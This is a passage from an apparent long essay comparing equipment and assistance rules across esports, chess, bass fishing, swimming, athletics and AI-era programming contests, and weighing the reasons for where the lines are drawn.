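In its March announcement, EA said it was designing its detection system to tell cheating hardware from accessibility tools. Some disabled players use adapters to combine or reassign buttons they can't reach, and the resulting inputs may resemble automation in the data a server receives. EA has not published how often its system confuses the two. It permanently bans confirmed cheats and refuses "appeals for leniency", which does not rule out appeals that dispute the finding itself. FinalBoss, however, describes the policy as allowing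 no appeals.

Server checks cost players little privacy, since the server needs most of this information to run the game anyway.

### Reports and human reviewers

Players notice things that software misses, but they also report opponents merely for beating them. Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike*, used to ask experienced players to judge recordings of suspicious matches. In a 2018 talk, Valve's John McDonald said that these reviewers convicted in 15 to 30 per cent of cases that came from player reports and 80 to 95 per cent of cases that came from VACnet, a machine-learning system. VACnet was therefore good at predicting what reviewers would decide, but its high conviction rate is weaker evidence that they were right, because it was trained on their earlier verdicts.

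Human review doesn't prevent every mistake. In September 2026 a well-known streamer reported a cheater in *Wardogs*, a new shooter, and was permanently banned instead. The game combines AI detection with human review, and a human moderator had mixed up the two players, according to *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026). The developer, Bulkhead, quickly reversed the ban and its chief executive apologised, though a player with no audience might have waited longer.

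Reviewers can also be slow to notice an obvious case. GamesRadar+'s *After asking "how am I not banned"* is about a streamer of the shooter *Arc Raiders* who asked that question before the developer, Embark, issued a hardware ban for aimbotting. A hardware ban blocks the machine as well as the account, so the player can't return just by opening a new one.

Professional esports players have fewer rights than chess players in these disputes. Under the Year 4 rules of the Apex series, EA may audit accounts and match data and disqualify a whole team for one member's offence, and all its rulings are final. FIDE lets a banned player appeal to a court outside chess.

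### Supplied computers and the ZD Ultimate

At live events, organisers can control the equipment directly. Players in the Apex series may not log in to the supplied machines with a personal account, must hand over their phones during matches and must go through metal detectors and bag searches. They may bring their own controllers, but officials have to approve each one. These measures make it very hard to install an aimbot. They intrude on privacy more than a server check does, but only for a few days and only for a few hundred people who have agreed to them.

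The controller is the weak point because a modern one contains a small computer. In January 2026, about 12 hours before the $2 million ALGS championship began in Sapporo, Japan, officials banned the ZD Ultimate, the controller used by the player ImperialHal. Taylor-Hill's *ImperialHal Faces Controller Ban 12 Hours Before ALGS Championship* quotes his explanation that the controller had wireless functions that someone could change from a phone at any time, and macro functions that nobody could disable. *ALGS Champs 2026 Day 1 Recap* describes the problem as the ability to run scripts remotely.

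The ZD Ultimate also has extra buttons and paddles, which were not the reason for the ban. According to *ImperialHal Furious After Controller Banned 12 Hours Before Apex Legends Champs*, players may assign an action to an extra button but may not make one button perform several actions. An extra button on the back lets a player jump without taking a thumb off the aiming stick. This is more comfortable and probably gives an advantage, but the player still has to choose and time each action, whereas a macro does the timing for them.

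Chen reports in *ImperialHal's controller banned hours before $2 million ALGS 2026 Championship* that officials also barred a controller from another maker, Mojiang. The controller's users can set up macros and rapid fire through an app. With rapid fire, holding a button down has the same effect as pressing it repeatedly, which could help with weapons that fire in bursts.

Possession of the controller was enough for the ruling against ImperialHal, as possession of a phone is under FIDE's rules. Nobody showed that he had used a macro, but the function was always available, so neither the player nor an official could prove that it was off. Major League Fishing found a milder solution for sonar, because an angler can unplug the transducer and lock up the cable. A controller with a physical switch that cut off its wireless and macro functions might have passed inspection.

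ImperialHal's complaint about the timing of the ban was stronger than any complaint about the rule itself. He said that several players had used controllers with the same functions at the Esports World Cup, in an event run by the same series, and had not been banned from using them. Twogpedia's *ALGS Bans ImperialHal's Controller* found no public explanation from EA or Respawn at the time, and no updated hardware guidelines. Organisers need some freedom to act late because manufacturers keep adding functions, and the Esports World Cup's *Global Rulebook* for 2026 lets its organisers change rules without notice. But these functions were already known, and a list of approved models published weeks earlier would have given players time to practise with a legal one.

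ImperialHal led the tournament's individual statistics after the first day with a replacement controller. One day is a small sample, but his result does not suggest that he had depended on the banned functions.

### Valve's ruling on keyboards

Valve faced a similar question in 2024 about players it could not inspect. In *Counter-Strike*, a player who shoots while running usually misses. The quickest way to stop is to tap the key for the opposite direction, which is called counter-strafing. A player running left has to release the left key and press the right one at almost the same moment. If the presses overlap, the two directions cancel out and the player stops more slowly, and a gap between them also wastes time.

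In July 2024 Razer added a function called Snap Tap to some of its keyboards, and other manufacturers offered similar functions. When the player presses a second direction key, the keyboard cancels the first even if it is still held down, so the player no longer has to time its release.

On 19 August 2024, Valve banned scripts and hardware that automate the coordination of movement and shooting in *Counter-Strike*, which it considered a core skill of the game. It said it would remove players from matches on its official servers if it suspected them of producing several actions from a single input. It also disabled in-game commands that combined several movement or attack actions, some of which players had used for the same purpose. Evo's distinction between macros in the game and macros in the hardware did not apply here, because Valve decided that players should coordinate movement and shooting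 themselves.

Valve's ruling did not ban other expensive keyboards, including those with keys that respond to a very light touch or reset as soon as the finger begins to lift. These keys register the player's inputs sooner, but each press still produces one action and each release ends it. The ruling therefore allows keyboards to register finger movements faster, but not to register movements the player didn't make.

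The two rulings use nearly the same distinction but apply it to different things. Officials in Sapporo could hold the controller, so they judged what it could do. Valve can't examine keyboards in millions of homes, so it has to infer automation from the inputs that reach its servers. A player with very good timing might occasionally look automated, and someone might not know that a new keyboard has the function switched on. Removal from one match, which is much milder than a permanent ban, is a sensible penalty for such evidence.

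The same function can even be compulsory in another game, where it removes an odd advantage instead of replacing a skill. Leverless controllers, popular in fighting games, have a button for each direction in place of a joystick, so a player can press left and right together, which a joystick doesn't allow. *2XKO Competitive Permitted Peripherals*, Riot Games' rules for its fighting game *2XKO*, requires these controllers to resolve the conflicting inputs themselves, and owners of older ones have to update or modify them. Keyboard players may not use outside scripts for this, because Riot counts such scripts as macros and wants the game itself to handle keyboard inputs.

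### Programs that watch the screen

Some newer aimbots use computer vision to recognise opponents in the image on the screen, then move the player's aim towards them. Because they work from the image, they don't have to read or alter the game's memory, and software that looks for such interference may miss them, though the server still receives the resulting aim. In 2021 the developer of one such program, advertised as working on consoles too, withdrew it at Activision's request.

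Organisers have had little difficulty classifying these programs. They are third-party helpers that aim for the player, so the existing bans cover them.

Displays with built-in AI are harder to detect. In January 2024 the manufacturer MSI showed a monitor that analyzes the small map in *League of Legends* and marks the side from which an enemy is approaching. The monitor uses its own processor, so anti-cheat software on the computer may find nothing unusual. Server data offers little evidence either, because a player who turns to face an approaching enemy may simply have looked at the map. The monitor takes over part of the perceiving, as live sonar does for an angler, but leaves the response to the player. A year later Razer demonstrated Project Ava, an AI coach that analyzes a game and can take over part of the deciding by giving advice during play.

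The Year 4 rules of the Apex series don't mention AI displays by name, but they prohibit "any external software designed to give the Competitor an unfair advantage", which seems broad enough to include software inside a monitor. The distinction between comfort and automation also applies fairly well to these displays. A setting that brightens dark areas changes the whole picture and still leaves the player to spot the opponent, while a monitor that marks the opponent automates that task.

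The question hardly arose at the championship in Sapporo because the series had an official monitor, the INZONE M10S, according to Sony's *Gaming Gear*. In online qualifiers, players use their own screens, so an organiser would probably need a camera pointed at the player's desk to enforce a ban, much as Chess.com now requires for its prize events.

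## Which reasons explain where the lines are drawn

FIDE, the fishing leagues and game developers all say their rules protect the skill a contest tests. People who argue about those rules also bring up money, television, old records and the health of fish. Seven reasons for banning or limiting a machine keep coming up. Each combines a principle about contests with a claim about the machine, and a critic can reject either part.

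- Replaced skill: the skill a contest exists to test should decide who wins, and the machine does much of the work that calls for this skill.
- Cost: wealth should not decide who wins, and the machine gives an advantage only to those who can pay for it.
- One dominant style: a good contest rewards several ways of competing, and the machine leaves only one that can win.
- Watching: organisers should keep the contest worth watching, and the machine makes it duller.
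- Records: people should be able to compare results from different years, and the machine raises results too much for that.
- Harm: a contest should not damage anything outside it, and the machine makes damage more likely, for instance by helping anglers deplete a fish stock.
- Enforcement: organisers should not adopt rules they can't enforce, and they could enforce a complete ban on the machine but not a limit on its use.

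The table compares these reasons with the rules. Chess organisers ban engines during most games, fishing leagues disagree about live sonar, and many developers build aim assist into their games.

| Reason | Chess engines | Live sonar | Aim assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced skill | Strong case for the ban | Some case, mainly for a limit | Some case, but developers allow it |
| Cost | No case, since Stockfish is free, but the ban remains | Weak case, since most professionals own it | No case, since it comes with the game |
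| One dominant style | Some case against engine preparation, which is legal | Good case for a limit | Some case at close range, where Respawn has weakened it |
| Watching | Good case, since top games would nearly all be draws | Disputed | Little evidence |
| Records | Good case, though few people rely on it | Weak case, since catches depend on the lake | Weak case, since updates keep changing the games |
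| Harm | No case | Little evidence so far | No case |
| Enforcement | Good case at the board, but some correspondence organisers allow engines for this reason | Weak case, since officials can lock up a transducer | No case, since the developer sets the amount |

### How well the reasons fit the rules

The best explanation for the ban on chess engines is that they replace the skill being tested. Giving every player equal access to them would not solve this problem. Correspondence chess players already have equal access, and nearly all their top-level games end in draws.

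The same reason does not easily explain aim assist, which takes over part of the aiming in games that plainly test aiming. Developers can explain it as a way to make up for the thumbstick only when controller players face people with a mouse. But *Apex Legends* keeps its stronger setting in lobbies where everyone is on a console, and the controller-only Call of Duty League also has aim assist.

In a more careful version of the argument, the line depends on whether enough skill remains to separate the competitors once everyone has the machine. Very little remains when everyone has an engine, but controller players with identical aim assist still differ in movement, position, teamwork and the rest of their aiming. This version therefore fits the rules on both engines and aim assist. It doesn't explain the NPFL's complete ban on sonar, because anglers who all have sonar also differ greatly in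 skill. Fuller objects instead that sonar makes the contest test the wrong skill.

Cost is a poor guide to what organisers ban. Free chess engines are banned, while live sonar, which costs thousands of dollars, is legal at many fishing tournaments. Equal access matters more as a condition that organisers set on equipment they already want to allow. Major League Fishing lifts its sonar limit when it supplies everyone's boat, and the swimming and athletics federations have required manufacturers to put new equipment on sale before competitors use it.

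People also call banned help unfair because only cheats have it. The Norwegian philosopher Sigmund Loland, in *Should use of performance-enhancing drugs be banned in sport?*, accepts that breaking a rule to gain an advantage is unfair, but points out that that unfairness can't show whether the rule should exist. Murray, in *Making Sense of Fairness in Sports*, writes that the challenge of banned drugs is "less about fairness than about meaning". Consulting an engine cheats the opponent in a FIDE tournament but not in an ICCF game, where the rules allow it.

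The worry about a single dominant style fits the sonar rules well, especially those that limit use to part of the day or season. But dominance alone can't be enough reason to restrict something. Loland (2009), in *The Ethics of Performance-Enhancing Technology in Sport*, recalls that Dick Fosbury's "flop" in the high jump met opposition in the 1960s, as did Jan Boklöv's V-style in ski jumping two decades later. Both techniques took over, and Loland calls both men heroes of their sports. An opponent of sonar can reply that Fosbury found a better way to use his own body, whereas an angler with sonar gets information from a machine. That distinction is reasonable, but it repeats the argument about replaced skill.

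Whether a machine spoils a competition for viewers depends partly on who sees its output. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer whose website showed Carlsen's games with Stockfish's analysis, told Wilkenfeld that without the analysis "the drama wouldn't be there in the same way". Viewers enjoy seeing the best move because the players have to find it for themselves. Cooke and colleagues note that fishing broadcasters can show the angler's sonar picture live. That would address Balog's complaint that viewers are left looking at the back of an angler's head, but it wouldn't satisfy people who came to see other kinds of fishing.

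If biologists find harm to fish stocks, that would be a reason to restrict everyone who fishes a lake, including the many who never enter a tournament.

Difficulty of enforcement has led chess organisers to opposite rules. In over-the-board play, no arbiter could check that a player had consulted an engine only twice, which favours a complete ban. Some correspondence chess organisers could not enforce any ban, so they gave up on having one. Organisers can therefore use ease of enforcement to choose between rules once they have decided that the help is objectionable, but not to decide whether it is.

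### Swimsuits and running shoes

The argument from records should be strongest in swimming, where everyone races over the same distances and times from different decades are listed together. In 2008 and 2009 many swimmers wore full-body suits, the fastest of which were made of polyurethane and helped swimmers float. They broke 66 world records in 50-metre pools in 2009, more than in any other year, according to World Aquatics' *Summer McIntosh conquers the once unbreakable 200m butterfly world record* (2026). They set 43 of these at that summer's world championships in Rome, according to Infobae's *Olympic Newsdesk FINA WC Close Japanese Olympic Leader Remembered* (2021).

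On 24 July 2009 the congress of FINA, the international swimming federation now called World Aquatics, voted to allow only textile suits. The United States had proposed the change, and DW's *Competitive swimming* (2009) reports that an overwhelming majority supported it. Under FINA's rules (2009), from 1 January 2010 men's suits could extend only from navel to knee, and women's from shoulders to knee. The material could be at most 0.8 mm thick, and the suit's buoyancy could not exceed 0.5 newtons, enough to hold up about 50 grams.

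The suits helped some swimmers more than others, which is a better argument against them than the claim in Swimming World's *The End* (2026) that "ability was replaced by technology" in that period. That claim is exaggerated, since the suits did not propel the swimmers. Swimming World (2022) notes that swimmers' bodies did not all benefit equally, and that not everyone could get the best suits. In a 200-metre freestyle lasting 102 seconds, a swimmer who gained 1 per cent more from the suit than a rival would gain about a second, enough to decide many finals. Giving everyone the same suit would have made access equal, but some swimmers would still have benefited more.

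FINA's treatment of the existing records is harder to explain by a concern for comparison. It kept all of the more than 250 records set between February 2008 and December 2009, according to Swimming World (2010), although others had suggested listing them separately or going back to the records from before 2008. Swimmers in textile suits therefore had to beat times set in suits they weren't allowed to wear. The last women's record from the period, Liu Zige's 2:01.81 in the 200-metre butterfly, set in 2009, lasted until 5 July 2026, when Summer McIntosh swam 2:01.65. Five men's records remained, including the 200-metre freestyle record of Paul Biedermann, who had welcomed the ban. The ban stopped swimmers from setting more such records, but if comparison across years had been FINA's main concern, separate lists would have served it better.

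World Athletics, the track and road running federation, was more lenient about shoes. According to Reuters' *New rules outlaw some of Nike's record-breaking shoes* (2020), Nike had combined thick, springy foam with rigid carbon plates and said the design could reduce the energy a runner needs at a given speed by up to 4 per cent. On 31 January 2020 World Athletics (2020) limited soles to a thickness of 40 mm and allowed only one such plate, with an exception for attaching spikes. From 30 April, athletes could compete only in shoes that had been on open sale for at least four months.

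These limits ruled out the three-plate shoes that Reuters says Eliud Kipchoge wore for the first marathon under two hours. They left Nike's Vaporfly Next% legal (the law firm Withers, *World Athletics allow Nike's Vaporfly Next% shoes, but fail to stem controversy*, 2020). The federation's president, Sebastian Coe, said it could not rule out shoes that had been generally available for a considerable time, but could prohibit anything that went further. In July, World Athletics (2020) added a scheme to make shoes available to unsponsored elite athletes, which directly addresses the argument from cost without a ban.

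The federation later tightened its rules for the track. World Athletics' *New athletic shoe regulations approved by Council* (2021) announced a 20 mm limit on sole thickness for all track and field events from 1 November 2024. Manufacturers got almost three years' notice because they had invested in thicker spikes. Road shoes can still have soles up to 40 mm thick, according to Coach Athletics' *World Athletics Rule Update*. World Athletics also considered limiting the energy a shoe returns to the runner, but decided against it because of the number of variables and the possible effect on manufacturers. Thickness measures the advantage less directly than energy return, but an official can check it after a race.

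The 2021 rules also prohibit any "sensing or intelligent" technology inside a shoe, now or in the future, though runners may still wear heart rate and speed monitors. The federation banned this type of help before it had become a problem.

The swimming and athletics federations both faced equipment that made nearly everyone faster. Swimming banned the suits, while athletics allowed the shoes that were already in the shops. None of the seven reasons explains that difference. Runners need some kind of shoe and swimmers don't need a suit that floats, but that doesn't explain why the limit for road shoes is 40 mm rather than 25 mm.

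### MacIntyre, Nguyen and Loland on the point of a contest

The argument from replaced skill needs an account of which skills a contest should test. Suits's definition of a game does not specify them, but other philosophers have tried to.

Alasdair MacIntyre's book *After Virtue* (1981) describes chess as a practice, his term for a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. In his example, an adult offers a seven-year-old candy for playing chess, and more candy for winning. A child who wants only the candy has every reason to cheat if cheating works. In time, the child may come to value what MacIntyre calls the goods internal to chess, such as its particular kind of analysis, imagination and competitive intensity. By cheating, the child would then lose those goods. Candy, money and fame are external goods, which a person can get in many other ways.

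On this account, a player who secretly copies an engine's moves can win the external goods but none of the internal ones. Sonar is a harder case because working out where bass are without a screen is a good internal to fishing, but using one skilfully might be another. MacIntyre expected practices to develop, so the question isn't settled just because anglers used to manage without sonar.

MacIntyre thought that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. In a post that Cooke and colleagues quote, Wendlandt, the professional who wants live sonar out of B.A.S.S. events, similarly says that people can't really understand how it undermines the sport "unless you do it at my level". But other professionals at his level disagree, so experience alone isn't enough to judge the matter, though it may be necessary.

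Some internal goods lie outside the contest. In *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, published in Persuasion, Sam Kahn misses the sessions after tournament games in which players and onlookers argued about what should have happened. Now an opponent settles the question by typing the moves into an engine. For Kahn, enjoyment of the game "begins only once the gadget is put away". FIDE's ban ends with the game, so it doesn't protect these discussions.

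C. Thi Nguyen's *Games* starts from design instead of tradition. Nguyen argues that game designers work in the medium of agency, because they set players' goals, abilities and obstacles, and players adopt this way of acting while the game lasts. On this view, aim assist in *Apex Legends* is an ability the designer gave the player, much like running speed or jump height, and the game had no earlier, purer skill of aiming for it to corrupt.

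In Nguyen's view, a good design can make the struggle itself satisfying, for instance when a player's abilities are only just equal to the task. Slowing the crosshair a little may bring a thumbstick player closer to that point, while an aimbot makes the task far too easy. Nguyen's account therefore fits aim assist better than MacIntyre's. It is less helpful in the dispute between controller and mouse players, because a game can give both a satisfying struggle and still be unfair when they compete against each other. It also fits fishing less well, which nobody designed, although a league that bans sonar for four events is designing its own contest.

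Loland describes three views of what athletic performance is for. In the relativist view, any technology is acceptable if it serves an outside goal such as profit or national prestige. In the narrow view, performance and progress are valuable for their own sake. Athletes must have equal equipment during competition, so that the result measures them accurately, but there should be no restrictions on how they prepare. In the wide view, which Loland prefers, sport is a way to develop human excellence, so athletes must understand their performance, control it and be responsible for it.

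The narrow view fits the rules of chess well, since FIDE strictly controls what players do at the board but does not restrict their preparation. A defender of the wide view would also ban engines at the board, because a player who follows one gives up control of the moves, but should also be uneasy about a grandmaster who plays fifteen memorised computer moves without understanding them.

The wide view is more favorable to live sonar than opponents of sonar might expect. In another version of the argument, Loland holds that technology adds to the value of sport if it demands skill, everyone has equal access to it and it carries no unnecessary risk. Using sonar takes skill, and most professionals have the equipment. Loland objects mainly to help, such as drugs, that outside experts administer and that works without the athlete's effort. He would still have to weigh the skill that sonar demands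 against the skill it makes unnecessary, and his theory includes no method for comparing them.

### The objection that every line is arbitrary

One objection is that all equipment helps, so organisers are only defending the equipment they grew up with. An angler who objects to live sonar still uses a carbon rod and probably a downward sonar, and 39 mm soles help a runner almost as much as 41 mm soles.

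Justice Antonin Scalia took a similar position in 2001, when the US Supreme Court decided whether the disabled golfer Casey Martin could ride in a cart during professional tournaments. Scalia argued in dissent that games have no purpose beyond amusement, so their rules are all arbitrary and judges can't call some of them essential and others not.

The usual reply is that a limit can serve a good purpose even if its exact value is arbitrary. A town has good reason to set a speed limit, even though it could choose 48 or 52 kilometres per hour instead of 50. Similarly, moving the 40 mm limit on sole thickness by a millimetre would hardly matter, but without a limit manufacturers could keep adding foam.

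This reply answers the claim that no line has a justification, but it doesn't show that any particular line is a good one. The purpose has to be real, and the organiser has to apply it consistently. Major League Fishing doesn't do so when it exempts events with identical boats. The exact position of a line can also matter a great deal to those it affects. A sole limit of 35 mm might have served the federation's purpose just as well, but it would have hurt any company whose best shoe had a thicker sole.

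Some lines follow a difference in kind, so organisers don't have to choose a number. Valve says that one press should not produce several actions in *Counter-Strike*, and the NPFL says that sonar must not show a live picture. Competitors can see the point of such rules more easily than the point of a numerical limit. Organisers can still disagree about which difference matters, as the NPFL and Major League Fishing do over 360-degree sonar.

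Loland doesn't think the difficulty of drawing exact lines is a serious problem for the wide view. He follows Murray in treating grey areas as signs that something morally important is at stake and needs continued discussion. That seems right about sonar, since anglers wouldn't argue so much about it if they thought the answer didn't matter.

### Aids for disabled competitors

The majority in Martin's case disagreed with Scalia. The court held by seven votes to two that the essence of golf is making shots, so the PGA Tour had to let Martin use a cart despite its rule that players walk. Martin had a circulatory disorder that made walking painful and dangerous, and the court accepted that he was more tired with a cart than other players were without one. The cart made it easier for him to take part, but he still had to hit every shot himself.

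Chess follows the same principle. FIDE's Laws allow an assistant to move the pieces for a player who can't, and a blind player may follow the game by touch on a second board. Neither arrangement helps the player choose a move, as an engine would, so an engine couldn't count as such an aid, however severe the player's disability.

The principle is harder to apply when a disability affects the ability that the contest tests, as it can in sprinting. In 2008 the athletics federation barred Oscar Pistorius, a South African runner who had lost both legs below the knee, because of his carbon-fibre running blades. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the decision that year, finding that the federation had not proved an overall advantage. In 2020 the same court ruled against Blake Leeper, an American with similar blades, largely because they made him taller than he would probably have been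 with biological legs. In both cases the court had to consider how the athlete would have run with biological legs, which cannot be measured in a race.

Shooting games have the same problem with aiming. The matches Sako and colleagues organised support giving aiming help to disabled people who play for fun. A championship organiser would have to decide how much help makes up for a disability and how much goes beyond it, and the answer would differ from person to person. Letting players move a command to a button they can reach avoids this difficulty, because they still do the aiming and timing themselves.

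Equipment rules can also exclude people by accident. The swimming rules of 2010 allowed no variation for individual swimmers. World Athletics lets athletes have shoes adapted for medical reasons, though since 2022 they have needed its approval first. Allowing exceptions takes more work than applying one rule to everyone, and some athletes may try to abuse them, but it means a runner with an unusual foot doesn't have to risk injury to comply with the rules.

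### Who decides what the contest tests

Spurrell (2026) argues in *Swimming's Flip Turn* that sports bodies should base their decisions about new technology on a vision for the sport, and blames the crisis of 2008 and 2009 on years without meaningful regulation of suits. But swimmers, officials and suit makers may all have different visions, and someone has to choose between them.

In sports with an international federation, an organisation of national bodies formally makes the decision. FINA's congress voted on the principle of textile suits and, according to FINA (2009), let its smaller Bureau adjust the details as the technology developed. Most members sell no swimsuits, which may have made it easier for them to vote against the manufacturers. A federation can also give companies considerable influence. In athletics, World Athletics (2020) called shoe manufacturers "major investors in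 our sport", invited them to help assess new shoes, and considered their costs when it chose its later limits.

MacIntyre thought this tension was unavoidable. A practice needs institutions to survive, and institutions need money and status, so they are always at risk of putting these external goods first. A league has to think about money to keep holding tournaments. But when the NPFL bans sonar to stand out from its rivals, or another league allows it to please a sponsor, an angler can't tell from the rule alone whether the league was thinking about fishing or about business. Loland's relativist would see no problem in either case.

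Private leagues have to keep their competitors. Pressure from anglers helped persuade B.A.S.S. and Major League Fishing to tighten their sonar rules, and some anglers fish in more than one league. The three leagues can therefore offer different versions of professional bass fishing and see which ones anglers and viewers prefer. The most popular version isn't necessarily the best test of fishing, but the leagues don't all have to use the same rules.

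Chess players have a similar choice because nobody owns chess. FIDE controls its titles and ratings, which gives its rules great weight, but it can't stop the ICCF from running a world championship that allows engines, or anyone else from organizing games with a shuffled starting position.

A game publisher has much more power. EA controls both the strength of aim assist in *Apex Legends* and the rules of the main competition. It has to consider a few professionals and a very large number of people who play for fun, many of them with controllers, and the two groups may want different things from aim assist. Respawn did reduce aim assist in cross-play after complaints, but mouse players who still think it is too strong can't start a rival league with a weaker setting unless EA provides that setting. They can try to persuade EA, switch to a controller or play another game.

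## What these rules imply for AI help in contests, schools and work

Teachers, employers and prize juries now have to set rules for chatbots, much as FIDE did for chess engines. It helps to ask first why someone wants the work done. A company that orders a program wants it to work, and a patient wants a correct diagnosis. A teacher who sets a programming exercise usually has a working answer already and uses the student's answer as evidence of what the student can do. Writing it also gives the student practice.

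Engines are banned mainly because they replace the skill being tested, and the same reason applies to exams and exercises. If a chatbot writes the answer, the teacher learns nothing about the student and the student gets no practice. This reason mostly doesn't apply to a company's program or a patient's diagnosis. The customer and the patient have no reason to prefer a slower method, just as Smith, the concert-goer in Suits's dialogue, had no reason to avoid the quickest road. They may object to AI because it makes mistakes or exposes private data, but those objections weaken as the tools improve, while the case for banning engines in chess gets stronger.

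### Interviews, essays, prizes and papers

When an employer sets a job candidate a coding task, it is purely a test, and the code will be thrown away. But the employer wants to predict how the candidate will do in a job that probably involves AI. In 2025 the design software company Canva told engineering candidates that it expected them to use AI tools in technical interviews. That makes sense as long as the task is hard enough to show differences between candidates who use AI. If the AI can do the whole task, everyone hands in similar code, much as top correspondence chess players draw nearly all their games.

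The right rule for student essays depends on what the course teaches. A history teacher can reasonably accept AI help with spelling and grammar, but a teacher of English as a foreign language may have to forbid it. FIDE similarly lets an assistant move the pieces for a disabled player but not suggest a move. A single AI rule for a whole school will therefore suit some courses badly.

Art juries must decide whether to reward a picture or a person's skill in making it. In 2022 Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture from the image generator Midjourney. The judges later said they hadn't realised the picture was AI-generated but would have given him the prize anyway. The next year the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI image and turned the prize down, arguing that AI images and photographs shouldn't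 compete with each other. Both positions are reasonable, because the rules can depend on whether a contest judges pictures or photographers' skill.

Readers of a scientific paper mainly want it to be correct, but universities also treat authorship as evidence of who can do research. The preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, focuses on correctness. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. It requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. An author who used AI and checked everything would not break this rule.

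### How well AI does on contest problems

In the main programming and mathematics contests, AI now equals or beats the best people. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points in 2025 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored all 42 (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the models worked without human help. An American investor, Deedy Das, then gave the same problems to four more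 models and reported full marks for each.

AI has outscored the best humans in programming contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that worked on the 2026 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, with the same time limit, internet restrictions and number of submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11.

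The Japanese site AtCoder invites the world's best programmers to its World Tour Finals each year. In 2025 a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division, where contestants seek the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve exactly. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won that division easily in 2026, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. OpenAI also solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Nobody won the 600,000 yen that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), was on offer to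 a human who beat the AI and finished first.

Contestants at home can now use models nearly as capable. On 21 November 2026, only one of 519 contestants in a top-division round on Codeforces, the largest online contest site, solved a problem about a two-player game, and he did so in the 110th minute of the two-hour round. Five days later, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) gave the problem to three commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after about 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after about 15.5, and both programs were right on all 10,000 small test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was going to run a check before answering, but the testers had switched off its tools, so it produced no solution. The winner had six other problems to work on, so the times aren't directly comparable. Even so, a contestant who had secretly pasted the problem into a model could have outscored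 nearly everyone on it.

### What the contests allow

The IMO and the ICPC rely on supervision. IMO contestants may bring writing and drawing instruments but no calculator, computer or phone. In the ICPC, three students share one computer, which has no internet access under the rules the ICPC published for a regional contest in Thailand. *FAIR*, a study of AI in programming contests (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reports that the ICPC and IOI also search participants on entry and run on isolated local networks. Like FIDE's ban on electronic devices, these rules can be enforced without proof that a contestant consulted an AI. They also work on a large scale, as the ICPC counted 60,948 students at 1,312 sites in its 2026 season.

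Online sites can't do this, so they have to specify which uses of AI they forbid. Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov set out the site's rule in September 2024. During a round, contestants may use AI to translate the problem and to complete routine code. They may not give it the problem to solve or ask it why their program failed. If two contestants submit matching code that wasn't public before the round, Codeforces treats that as evidence of cheating. This can catch two people who copied the same AI answer, but not someone who rewrote it. When a user pointed out that an AI could write different code each time, Mirzayanov replied that the site also couldn't tell whether a large team was helping a contestant.

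AtCoder is stricter in its algorithm contests, where each problem has an exact solution. The rules from AtCoder (2025) allow AI during a contest only for translation, with a prescribed prompt that tells the model to do nothing else. They forbid even AI code completion, because a contestant could describe the solution in a comment and let the tool write it. Contestants may search the internet but must avoid AI summaries in the results. They may also use code that an AI wrote before the contest, just as chess players may use an engine to prepare.

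AtCoder first tried to allow limited use of AI in its heuristic contests. *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* called AI a tool that supports human creativity, and targeted only the automatic generation and selection of many candidate programs. But models soon became able to do most of the work from the problem statement alone, and an agent from Sakana AI won one of these contests against 804 people. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) therefore banned conversational AI from short heuristic contests starting on 29 August 2026. Three code-completion products are still allowed, because these contests require a lot of code and the products suggest the next lines without reasoning at length about the problem.

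AtCoder said it made the change because AI was replacing contestants' own reasoning and experiments, and because contestants who paid for expensive plans could get better models and more attempts. The cost argument is much stronger here than in chess, where the best engine is free.

For its long heuristic contests, AtCoder plans one division without AI and another that assumes everyone uses it. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit for each contestant, which would be the only AI they could use. Major League Fishing similarly supplies identical boats, but AtCoder's credit limit would also cap the amount of help.

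Other organisers have chosen simpler rules. LakeCTF is a hacking contest at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI completely because the best strategy had become to "optimize your agentic workflow" instead of learning about security. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026), who helped run another hacking contest, describes a widespread view among players that nobody could still place well without AI.

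By contrast, ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow web service faster, puts no limit on AI. whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers made the 2026 problem much larger than before because they assumed teams with AI would cope. Suits would recognise this as game design, since the organisers made the obstacle bigger to match the new means. This approach is natural for ISUCON because speeding up a web service is also paid work, done with whatever tools work.

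### Ratings and participation online

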